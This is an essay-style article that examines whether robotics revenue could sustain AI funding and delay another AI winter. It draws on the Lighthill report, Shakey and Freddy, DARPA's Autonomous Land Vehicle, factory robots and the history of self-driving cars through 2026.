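# Whether robotics can prolong AI progress and delay the next AI winter

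## The argument and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has gone through two long periods, traditionally dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, when sponsors withdrew funding after results fell far short of promises. Researchers call these periods AI winters. The present boom rests mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on the data centres that train and run them. Whether it will also end in a winter is an open question. Some people argue that AI is making robots more useful, and that revenue from robots, or investors' expectation of it, could keep AI research going after other funding ends.

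### What counts as a winter

In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed out that people may use "AI winter" to mean that overheated expectations have cooled, funding has fallen, or progress has stopped. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University replied that the term usually refers to funding, and that he would consider a drop in government money the serious sign. Salem Press, a reference publisher, instead describes winters as periods when research stagnates.

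Funding is the most useful measure of an AI winter here because the argument about robots is largely about money. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Erich Grunewald (2023) defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, so a loss of excitement alone does not count. He estimated a 5% chance of such a fall by 2030. He was writing in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and expected chatbots to become profitable within a year or two if they were not already.

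The threshold is easy to meet. By Grunewald's own figures, corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped 49% from 2014 to 2015, but hardly anyone remembers that as a winter. A reader called titotal objected that the dot-com crash would probably count as an internet winter under this definition, although internet use kept growing every year. The same reader thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, with steady investment, wide use and few new advances. Grunewald agreed that investment could halve without a real winter. He said he had deliberately chosen a threshold that was easy to meet, to show that a winter was unlikely even so. One bad year is therefore weak evidence of a winter. Here, "AI winter" means a sharp fall that lasts for several years, with 50% as the threshold where one is needed.

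This caution matters in late 2026 because AI share prices have fallen sharply. *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), an opinion column in NDTV Profit, puts the average fall among companies that work only on AI at 53% and predicts that funding will dry up in 2027. But share prices are a poor measure of investment. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell more than 14% early on November 12, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). They rose more than 25% before the market opened on November 23, when the board reinstated him (The Straits Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Neither move had much to do with what AI systems can do. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) describes a crash in AI shares and a jump in AI capabilities in the same weeks,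 though Cahn, as an early-stage investor, has reasons to see it that way.

Quarterly funding figures are also misleading. Worldwide venture funding fell by about two-thirds, from more than $300 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $98.4 billion in the third, according to Inc. Russia, which draws on data from Crunchbase and PitchBook. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the robotaxi company Waymo raised $180 billion of the first quarter's total, so a few very large deals explain most of the drop. The figures also include venture funding outside AI and leave out what the big technology companies spend from their own income.

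A deliberate pause for safety differs from a winter, in which developers want to go on but cannot find the money. In a pause, a developer or a government stops work that somebody is still willing to pay for, so income from robots would not shorten it. However, Grunewald lists restrictive legislation among the possible causes of a winter, and in the AIhub discussion Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol asked whether regulation and public resistance might bring one on. Steve Hanson doubted it because he expected the big shifts to come from corporate money. A pause long enough to drive investors away would become a winter by the 50% test, whatever the reason for it.

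### Money and capability

Start-up founders use "runway" to mean the time left before their cash runs out. AI has a financial runway, which is how long investors and customers will keep paying, and a capability runway, which is how long researchers can keep improving their systems before they run out of workable ideas, data or computing power.

Stalled progress usually leads to a loss of funding, rather than the reverse. Grunewald's list of the most likely causes of a winter within a decade included larger models ceasing to improve, models failing on situations unlike their training data, and a shortage of good data. These are all failures of capability, and they would lead to a winter because disappointed investors would leave. But a lack of money can also slow progress first. A commenter on his post, aogara, noted that spending on a single training run had been growing about tenfold every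 two years. At that rate, a run would cost $100 billion by 2032, about three times Google's whole research budget at the time of writing. Progress could therefore slow even if spending kept rising, but less quickly.

Robots could in principle delay a shortage of either money or data. Sales, or the hope of sales, would bring in money. Robots also record camera footage, joint movements and the motion of objects, which web text does not contain. aogara expected high-quality text to run short before 2030 and saw promise in models that combine images with language, partly because images would let the supply of data keep growing. Robot recordings would also add to that supply, if what a model learns from them proves useful outside robotics.

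### The four steps

Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and it needs all of them.

1. AI makes robots more useful. This fails if a robot that folds shirts neatly in a demonstration drops every tenth one in a customer's laundry, so that a person has to stand beside it.
2. Robots earn money, or credibly promise to. This fails if the robot does the job but costs more to buy, repair and supervise than the wages it saves.
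3. That money or experience advances AI itself. This fails if a maker of warehouse robots spends its profit on more motors and grippers, and its recordings of cardboard boxes teach a general model nothing new.
4. The support is large enough, and it holds when other AI funding falls. This fails if the investors who abandon chatbot companies abandon robot companies in the same month.

On the first step, Grunewald's explanation of why driverless cars took so long applies to many other machines. Driving consists of many subtasks, and failing at any one of them can mean failing at the whole task. The last tenth of the work is harder than everything before it, so a system can look almost ready for years.

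The strong form of the second step is that robots make money, and the weak form is that investors believe they will. That belief can support AI long before any robot turns a profit, but it is also the first thing to disappear in a downturn. Pepper, a four-foot humanoid, shows that a robot can be much more appealing than it is profitable. Its production stopped in 2021 after 27,000 units, according to the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming*, and investors are now putting large amounts of money into humanoids again.

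The third step is easy to overlook because the word "AI" covers both the robot's software and the field as a whole. According to *エヌビディアが打ち出した｢フィジカルAI｣ワールド*, in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, a chatbot's answers come from chips in a data centre, whereas a robot or a driverless car runs its model on a chip inside the machine. Much of what a robot's buyer pays for computing therefore goes into hardware that will never train a larger model. But robot makers also rent data centres to train their models, so some of the money still reaches the infrastructure that the rest of AI uses.

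The fourth step needs both size and independence, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *s* be the share of AI investment that goes to robotics. Suppose that robotics funding falls by a fraction *r* in a downturn and all other AI funding by a fraction *d*. Total investment then falls by

(1 − *s*) × *d* + *s* × *r*.

If investment in the rest of AI falls by 60% and investment in robotics does not fall, robotics must already make up more than a sixth of AI investment to keep the total fall under 50%. If robotics falls by 30%, it must make up more than a third. If robotics also falls by 60% because it depends on the same investors, no share is large enough. A small robotics sector could help only by growing fast while the rest shrank.

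There are reasons to doubt that robotics is independent of the wider AI market. Waymo raised its money in the same quarter as the three largest private AI developers. Asian Robotics Review, a trade publication, expects that a sharp AI correction would slash the valuations of speculative robot companies and put the weaker ones out of business. It sees better prospects for ordinary industrial and warehouse robots with a clear return. These might even gain funding, since large companies would keep paying for machines that protect their own supply of labour. If that is right, the most independent part of robotics is the part that least needs new AI. *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter* (Fisher, 2025) treats robotics as a field to be protected from a winter, which is nearly the reverse of the argument that robotics can delay one.

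Robots might also hasten an AI winter. In the AIhub discussion, Steve Hanson warned that an overhyped device that failed dramatically in the marketplace would cause a backlash, and he mentioned the risk of accidents with self-driving cars. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University relayed a related worry from a colleague in industry, that companies might lose patience with self-driving cars before the cars worked. These companies had done well with speech recognition, where their engineers had twenty years of experience, but were now assigning teams to self-driving cars, where they had no experience.

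### What people said in 2019

People were already discussing the parts of the argument before the language-model boom. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who had bought Nvidia shares as a bet on AI, came closest to making the whole argument in December 2019. He was asking whether the AI boom of that time was a bubble, and he singled out robocars as an example of AI progress that "doesn't look much like a bubble". He thought they were close to a takeoff and expected them to bring in rising revenue for a decade. But he doubted that this would affect further AI development, beyond making investors modestly more confident. Of the argument's four steps, he accepted the first two, questioned the third and did not address the fourth.

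His forecasts have held up unevenly. He was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019, and he was plainly right. By 2023, spending on training runs was doubling every six to ten months, according to the figures Grunewald used. AI clearly did not decline over the five years or so after his forecast, an outcome he had given a 40% chance. He had given a 10% chance to a clear decline and 50% to a muddled picture.

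He expected robocars too early. One reader replied at the time that people had already been saying for about five years that they were close to taking off. In 2023 Grunewald still judged the cars too unreliable for wide use, although investors had put more than $12 billion into the sector in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade. Robotaxis have since become a paid service, but the money that sustained AI through those years came from elsewhere. McCluskey had noted that Nvidia got 24% of its revenue from data centres. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, that share was about 93%, or $89 billion of $96.2 billion, according to figures in Observer. Since no winter came, we cannot tell from those years whether robocar revenue would have softened one.

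Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, supplied the financial premise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said that well-funded companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were speeding the field up, and that this could end: "if AI doesn't start making people money, I expect another AI winter." By his argument, the money could come from any use of AI, so robots matter only if chatbots and other software earn too little. He was not especially hopeful about robots, saying that transferring skills from simulation to real machines "just barely works sometimes".

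The economist Robin Hanson (not the Steve Hanson of the AIhub discussion) gave the sceptical case a few days later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people had pointed to impressive demonstrations of things machines could not do before, and from the outside the boom of 2019 looked no different. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which the pace of progress since makes hard to defend. His proposal that someone track how many American jobs machines had actually automated has held up better. It also applies to robots, which people often judge by short films of a machine doing one task well. The equivalent measure for robots would be hours of paid work without a human helper.

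### "The next wave"

The argument still has no canonical text. The best-known recent claim in its favour comes from Jensen Huang, who says that the next wave of AI is "physical AI", or AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Next AI Frontier* reports a talk at the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington in which he said that most AI systems lack the physical sense of a child or a pet. A dog that sees a ball roll off a kitchen counter runs round to fetch it, while to an AI the ball may have vanished. He hoped that factories would be highly robotic within ten years and would relieve a shortage of labour. At the CES trade show in January 2026, he said that robotics had reached its "ChatGPT moment" and that robots would become the next trillion-scale market, according to 林's Chinese-language report *〈CES 2026〉黃仁勳宣告物理AI落地 機器人時代真的來了！* (2026).

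These claims concern usefulness and earnings, the first two steps. Huang did not argue in either talk, as reported, that robot revenue would pay for general AI research, or that it would hold up if spending on data centres fell. The full argument has to be put together from his optimism about robots, Gleave's premise that AI must earn enough to justify its cost, and McCluskey's hope that a real industry would steady investors.

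Huang also has an obvious interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips that train robot models and the chips that run inside the robots. Arm, a chip designer competing for that business, has set up a division for physical AI. Techzine's *Arm and Nvidia are on the prowl for physical AI's 'ChatGPT moment'* finds the rhetoric somewhat premature and robotics a less compelling story for Nvidia than data centres. Huang could still be right, but Nvidia depends heavily on data centres. Its sales outside them, including games and cars, came to about $7 billion in the quarter to July 2026. If data-centre revenue halved, those businesses would have to grow roughly sevenfold to fill the gap.

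## Robot projects in the first two AI winters

Robots were among the most visible AI projects before both winters, but they did not prevent funding cuts either time. They may also have hurt funding, since a slow robot disappoints an audience more visibly than a program that fails on paper. The evidence for this is mixed, strongest for Britain in the early 1970s and much weaker for the United States in the late 1980s.

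### Shakey and Freddy

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed Shakey, a wheeled robot cart, from 1966 to 1972. According to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a selection from the project's technical reports, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the work through contracts with an Air Force centre, NASA and the Army Research Office. The aim was to develop AI techniques that would let a machine act independently in realistic surroundings, not to supply a robot cart to a customer. The team gave Shakey no arms and did no extensive research on vision so that it could concentrate on the programs that chose the robot's actions.

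The cart carried a television camera, a range finder and whisker-shaped touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer elsewhere in the building. The computer modeled Shakey's world as a list of logical statements that recorded, for example, which room the robot was in, which doors joined which rooms and which boxes stood in front of them. A planning program called STRIPS took a goal written in the same notation. It had a description of what had to be true before each action and what the action would change, and it searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and looked for an alternative when a step failed.

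One task that Nilsson reprints shows how Shakey's parts worked together. Shakey has to push a box in front of a particular door. On the way it finds an unknown box in its path, works out its size and position, and adds it to the model. PLANEX then finds that the same general plan covers a route through a different room, and sends the robot that way. STRIPS stores the plan and reuses part of it for the next task. The researchers wrote this account before they ran the experiment, so it is better evidence of the design than of how reliably the robot worked.

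The researchers also arranged Shakey's surroundings to suit it. The objects were plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and the lighting nearly eliminated shadows. They had used black paint at first but changed to red because the range finder needed some reflected light. Even so, the researchers thought their vision work might mainly show how hard vision would be in the real world. National Museums Scotland gives Shakey's speed as two metres per hour.

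Freddy, a robot at the University of Edinburgh, did the kind of manual work that Shakey's designers had avoided. Its mechanical hand hung from a frame above a movable table, with one camera pointing straight down and another at an angle. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, 1973) explains how Freddy put together a toy car, or a peg with rings, from a heap of parts. An operator first showed each part to the camera several times in each of its resting positions, and the computer built a description of the part's outline and holes. This took about two hours for half a dozen parts, and programming the assembly took about four more.

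Freddy then worked alone. It looked for parts it could recognise and laid them out in fixed positions. If some parts were still buried in the heap, it gripped a piece that stuck out and pulled. If that failed, it grabbed at the heap, and as a last resort it ploughed its hand through the heap and looked again. Once all the parts were in place, it fitted them together by touch.

Ambler and colleagues report that Freddy completed an assembly about nine times in ten and took an hour or two each time. The layout program could cope with mistakes and accidents, but the assembly program followed a fixed sequence and could not recover if something slipped. University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives a time of about 16 hours for building both a car and a boat from one mixed heap, and attributes the delay to the limited computing power for controlling the robot's movements.

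AI had clearly enabled these robots to do new things, which is the start of the argument's first step, but they were far from reaching the second. A factory would not pay for a machine that spent all morning on a toy car and spoiled one in ten, and neither team had claimed otherwise.

### The Lighthill report

A large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of British university science, helped start Edinburgh's AI department. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results. The concern may well have had a second cause. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the council had heard that the department's senior members were quarrelling about what AI research was for. Howe led one of the research groups involved, so he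 knew the quarrel at first hand.

The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies in a volume now available as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories and gave each a letter:

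- A, advanced automation, meant machines that replaced people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating text or assembling products.
- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, meant computer models that helped to explain brains and behaviour.
- B, building robots, was supposed to be a bridge between automation and the study of the brain.

He found some respectable work on automation and on the brain, although less than researchers had hoped. He did not think that robot building was connecting the two. Reports from the world's robot laboratories were "all disenchanting", and a machine needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes. Hand-eye coordination of the kind that an octopus can learn had turned out to need formidable engineering. Without that connection between automation and brain research, he saw no reason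 to treat AI as a single field. He expected it to lose prestige and then money, and its useful parts to join neighbouring subjects.

But Lighthill defined a robot unusually, as a device that mimics human functions without replacing people in any useful activity. He counted chess programs as robots, and also Terry Winograd's language program, although the blocks and table it discussed were imaginary. A robot that packed parcels commercially would have counted as automation. He thought factory assembly might be one of the most promising areas of automation, and he mentioned with approval a £40 million Japanese government programme to work on it. He therefore objected to general-purpose machines with no definite use, whether they were physical or only software, but not to robots that might do useful work.

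His main technical argument applied to software as much as to robots. The number of combinations that a program has to consider grows far faster than its store of knowledge, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, so he doubted that general methods would scale up. He considered machine translation the most notorious disappointment, and he thought that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. Ordinary engineering was doing well. The British authorities were satisfied that an automatic landing system for aircraft, which used no AI, would fail less than once in ten million landings.

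### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, argued that category B should stand for basic research into how any intelligent system could work, and that this research did not have to be useful to automation or brain science to be justified. He also objected to calling all of this research robotics, because the stigma attached to robots spread to work on language and vision. His objection is the best contemporary evidence for the claim that robotics was a liability for AI, since he was defending the field and raised it before the cuts.

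He did defend robots for one scientific purpose, which was to test programs on input that no programmer had tidied. Tidy descriptions can obscure how much of the work the programmer has done, and researchers had discovered how messy real images are only when they tried to process them. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which aircraft engineers use for testing. It would be odd to judge aerodynamics by whether the tunnel itself was useful. Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, and suggested that he should have asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh.

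The other two replies were less helpful to the robot builders. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and thought AI was a harmful label for a mixed set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could teach about human thought, and did not dispute Lighthill's scepticism about robotics as technology. Even Sutherland judged that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum on it immediately.

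John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that Lighthill's definition excluded the Unimates, the machines that most people called industrial robots. He also thought the comparison with aircraft landing was unfair, because the landing system had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. Finding and landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI, as would the harder task of driving a car in ordinary surroundings. But he conceded that AI techniques were "not nearly ready" for driving. He also criticised AI researchers for programming a computer to do something new and then announcing the result without explaining how it worked. Robot demonstrations are especially open to that criticism.

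### What the sponsors cut

The report damaged confidence in AI across British universities and at the research council, and the government stopped supporting the subject at most of those universities. Britain did not attempt another major national effort until 1982. In 1974, a committee at the University of Edinburgh recommended keeping AI research there but reorganising it. According to Howe, the university replaced the divided school with a single department and moved Michie into a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. In 1975, Ambler and colleagues published the full account of Freddy's assembly work in a journal, with a footnote describing the department that had built the robot as "now defunct". Harry Barrow, a member of the team, had moved to SRI by then.

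Robots certainly played some part in the loss of investment. National Museums Scotland attributes it to a research council report and a television programme that both cited Shakey and Freddy. However, Lighthill's published survey omits his comments on particular British projects, so it contains no verdict on Freddy to check against the robot's performance. The robots probably made the case against AI easier to present, and they gave Lighthill a heading to present it under. But the council seems unlikely to have been generous without them, since the Edinburgh department's quarrels and the failure of machine translation would still have given it reasons for doubt.

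The American cuts had less to do with robots. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research directly related to a military function, and DARPA's managers began pressing AI laboratories for usable results. DARPA did not fund a successor to Shakey after 1972, and the SRI group turned to software to advise mechanics on repairs. But speech recognition was at least as important a disappointment. DARPA ran a five-year program on it from 1971, then declined to fund the continuation researchers had hoped for, although one Carnegie Mellon University system had largely met the official targets.

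Robots did not end the British winter either. Howe credits the recovery mainly to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, because companies had begun to find practical uses for them. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, which funded joint projects between companies and universities, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, with robotics among the four areas that expanded. In this case the success of AI software brought money to robotics, the reverse of robotics sustaining AI.

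Edinburgh's researchers had some commercial ambitions. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded a company to sell POP-2, the programming language that Freddy used, but demand was too low to cover the development costs. The Edinburgh Turtle, a small motorised cart for teaching children to program, did better. Howe reports that British schools bought more than 1,000 of them from a small firm that made and sold them under a licence granted in 1981. The business was still far too small to support a research department.

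### Strategic Computing and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme to develop faster chips, parallel computers and AI software together. Japan had recently begun its Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build computers for AI, and American officials did not want to fall behind. DARPA chose three military applications to give the research definite goals: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate in their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993.

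The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the Army's application and the most photogenic of the three. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it near Denver under a contract that began in 1984. It was an eight-wheeled truck about the size of a delivery van, with a colour camera and a laser scanner in front and racks of computers inside. A decade earlier, McCarthy had used driving as his example of a problem AI was not ready for. DARPA was now making driving the public test of a very large programme.

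The vehicle found the road mainly by colour. Because pavement reflects relatively more blue light and the dirt beside it relatively more red, the program subtracted a weighted blue value from the red value at each point in the image and compared the result with a threshold to separate road from roadside. It used its last estimate of the road's position to decide which parts of the image to sample, then traced the road's edges and calculated where they lay on the ground ahead. Another program fitted a path between them. The method was simple enough for the computers of the time, but shadows, changing sunlight and mud on the pavement could cause errors.

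In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at about 3 km/h. Matthew Turk and his colleagues at Martin Marietta, who wrote the vision software, reported in 1988 that it had travelled up to 4.5 km and reached speeds of up to 10 km/h on a paved road in public demonstrations. In 1987 a team from Hughes, another defence contractor, drove the vehicle over open ground at about walking pace. This was considerable progress from Shakey's two metres per hour in a specially prepared room, but the vehicle was still far from being able to scout for an army.

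DARPA wound the project down in 1988. Demonstrations had taken up much of the effort, leaving engineers little time to install better methods from the university laboratories. The Army had no near-term use for what the vehicle could do. Jacob Schwartz, who became director of DARPA's computing office in 1987, was also sceptical of AI and wanted to concentrate the money on fewer things.

### McDermott's warning

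Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had anticipated something like this in 1984, during a panel on "the dark ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He described a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Japan's project and every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He said some people were already calling this scenario an AI winter.

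McDermott's warning is remarkable, but the vehicle's failure was only one of several that he said might come together, and he did not expect even a milder version of the scenario. The vehicle passed its early road tests, and DARPA dropped it anyway. This counts more heavily against the idea that robotics can delay an AI winter than a breakdown would have, because it suggests that a robot can make steady technical progress and still lose its sponsor if the sponsor sees no use for it soon.

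The commercial side of AI was already in trouble. Companies had bought many expert systems, then found that the rules were expensive to maintain and that the programs gave poor answers outside a narrow subject. Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, computers built for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The market for these computers collapsed around 1987, when general-purpose workstations could run the same software for less. Demand for expert systems and Lisp machines had not depended on the robot truck in Colorado, so a better truck would not have prevented their decline.

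A deficit-reduction law of 1985 also put pressure on DARPA's spending, and under Schwartz the agency made deep cuts to AI while continuing to support parallel computers. The vehicle was a small part of the budget. Martin Marietta's initial contract was worth a little over $10 million, about 1% of the extra billion, though DARPA also paid universities and other companies for work on vision and planning. The vehicle's slow public runs may have strengthened a few officials' doubts. But DARPA gave it up only after the market for Lisp machines had collapsed and Schwartz had taken over, which suggests that the project's end was mostly a result of the second winter.

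### Robots that had customers

Shakey, Freddy and the land vehicle were research demonstrations with no customers, so they cannot show what profitable robots would do for AI. Michie made essentially the same point. These projects are therefore weak evidence against the argument's second step. Factory robots provide a better test because they earned money throughout both winters.

According to National Museums Scotland, a Unimate, the first programmable industrial robot, started work in a car factory in 1961. By the early 1980s American companies expected a boom. General Motors formed a joint venture with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc in 1982, and Westinghouse bought Unimation, the maker of the Unimate, for $107 million soon afterwards. Then General Motors, by far the most important customer, cut its orders. American robot sales fell sharply in 1986 and 1987, and several large companies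 left the business. Westinghouse sold Unimation to the Swiss company Stäubli at the end of the decade.

The slump in American robots therefore came at almost the same time as the slump in American AI. The slumps had different immediate causes, but the two industries shared some customers. General Motors had also invested in Teknowledge, an expert-system company, and in several makers of machine vision. A manufacturer that had lost its enthusiasm for automation was unlikely to buy more of one kind to make up for buying less of another, so robots in the United States did not meet the independence requirement in the argument's fourth step.

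Japan is a good test of whether robot revenue can support AI research, because its robot industry kept growing. Japanese factories kept installing robots in large numbers through the late 1980s, and for most of that time the country had more of them than the rest of the world combined. There is little sign that revenue from these robots supported AI research. The Fifth Generation project depended on government money, and it ended in 1992 without the commercial success its planners had hoped for, even though robot makers had been prospering.

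The likely reason is that factory robots needed very little AI. An engineer moved the arm through a series of positions, and the robot repeated them thousands of times on parts that always arrived in the same place. Freddy's team had found this method tedious and too inflexible for a robot with sensors, and later developed RAPT, a language in which programmers could describe how the parts should fit together. According to the University of Edinburgh, commercial assembly robots continued to use lists of positions. Manufacturers had better uses for their research money, such as stronger motors and more accurate joints, and did not become sponsors of AI. The university's *Robot memories* records that in 1980 Edinburgh replaced Freddy with a PUMA arm bought from Unimation.

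So the 1980s support the second step and undermine the third. Robot makers could earn money for decades without much of it reaching AI. The comparison with today is limited, because a robot that runs a large neural network depends on AI in a way that a Unimate never did. Its maker therefore has a stronger reason to pay for better models, though it is unclear whether those payments would help AI outside robotics.

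### What survived

Ideas from Shakey remained in use after the project's funding ended. SRI's researchers developed a search method called A* to find routes for the robot. It looks first at the paths that seem likely to be shortest overall, and according to the Computer History Museum, it is now used in driving directions and computer games. Shakey's layered software, with simple movements at the bottom and planning above, also became a common design for later robots. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* cites Stanley, the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, as an example.

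Strategic Computing also paid for road-following research at Carnegie Mellon, where a group put computers and cameras into a Chevrolet van called Navlab. Researchers could ride in the van, and they used it to compare several ways of finding a road. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, described a system called ALVINN that replaced hand-written rules about colour with a small neural network. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse image from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on artificial pictures of roads, and it then steered Navlab along a 400-metre path through trees at half a metre per second. Later, the network learned from a person's steering during a few minutes of ordinary driving.

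This was the kind of learning from experience that the argument's third step describes, and it happened while AI funding was scarce. But Pomerleau had taken his training method, backpropagation, from general research on neural networks. ALVINN was a striking application of that research, but it brought in no revenue, and somebody else still had to pay for the van.

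## Self-driving cars, from winter warnings to paid service

Driverless cars are the best test of the argument so far, because no other robots that rely heavily on AI have gone through a full cycle of boom, slump and recovery. Investors and carmakers put tens of billions of dollars into them, lost patience in about 2022, and are now paying for a rapid expansion. AI as a whole had no winter in those years, but driverless cars had little to do with that.

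### From desert races to dated promises

In March 2004, sixteen years after giving up the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best of the 15 starters, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and Stanford's Stanley won. In November 2007 six teams completed a 60-mile course in traffic on the streets of a disused air base. Google hired several of the leading engineers in 2009 for its own car project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

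By then companies were announcing dates for self-driving cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, from 2018, lists the best-known forecasts. Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would be on the road in 2018, General Motors was aiming for 2019, and Ford for 2021. The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a public tally of such forecasts and reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) that none had come true, even late.

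Waymo had better grounds for confidence than most. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered the industry since 2016, described its position in *Self-Driving Cars*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In 2016, safety drivers in Google's test cars had to take over only about once every 5,000 miles, although the company had some discretion over which takeovers it counted. In 2018, Waymo ordered about 60,000 vehicles. Lee thinks its managers believed they were about to open a nationwide taxi service. The service they launched that year kept safety drivers for about two years and did not grow quickly until about 2023.

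### The warning of 2018

The missed dates led some researchers to expect trouble for AI as a whole. Filip Piekniewski, who worked on computer vision, argued in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) that confidence in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was starting to weaken, most visibly in autonomous driving. In the full essay, which VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he pointed out that test cars with Nvidia's system could not go ten miles in California without a person taking over. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help but had not managed it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had spent several seconds trying to classify her.

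He also argued that deep learning did not scale. Image-recognition networks had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times the computing power of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom. He wrote that more computing power helped little without much more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He would not guess when a winter would come or how deep it would be, but he was "pretty positive it is coming".

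Piekniewski's view of self-driving cars held up for roughly five years, but he was wrong about deep learning. Web text provided the large supply of real data he thought was missing, and language models kept improving as developers trained them on more of it. He also generalized too far from his evidence about driving. Federal investigators found that Uber kept the car's emergency braking disabled while the computer was driving, so the death in Arizona resulted partly from an engineering decision.

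The main weakness of his inference is that driving is an unusually demanding use of AI. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and a car has no refresh button. A technology can therefore be far too unreliable for driving and still earn a great deal elsewhere, which is roughly what happened.

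### Why it took so long

The self-driving cars of 2016 needed help once in 5,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's service areas have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses. If even one takeover in fifty had prevented such a crash, the cars would have been no safer than people without that help. The remaining failures also happened in unusual situations, where the cars had little experience. Lee's example is the scene of a fire or a collision, where the normal rules about lanes and signals may not apply and the car has to understand what the emergency workers want.

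In 2018, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that companies would have to cut safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year to be ready by the early 2020s, Popular Science reported. They managed 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. Cutting interventions by 60% a year would leave about 6% of the original number after three years. At 20% a year, the same reduction would take about twelve years.

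Even a safe car is hard to prove safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate, *λ*, the chance that it would cover *n* miles without a fatal accident would be

*e*^(−*λn*).

To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software changes, miles driven with the old version may no longer count. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company checks before it makes a major software change, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

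Companies can learn faster from nonfatal injury crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones. They can also simulate rare events, but neither method fully replaces experience on the road. Waymo did not reach 271.3 million driverless miles until June 2026.

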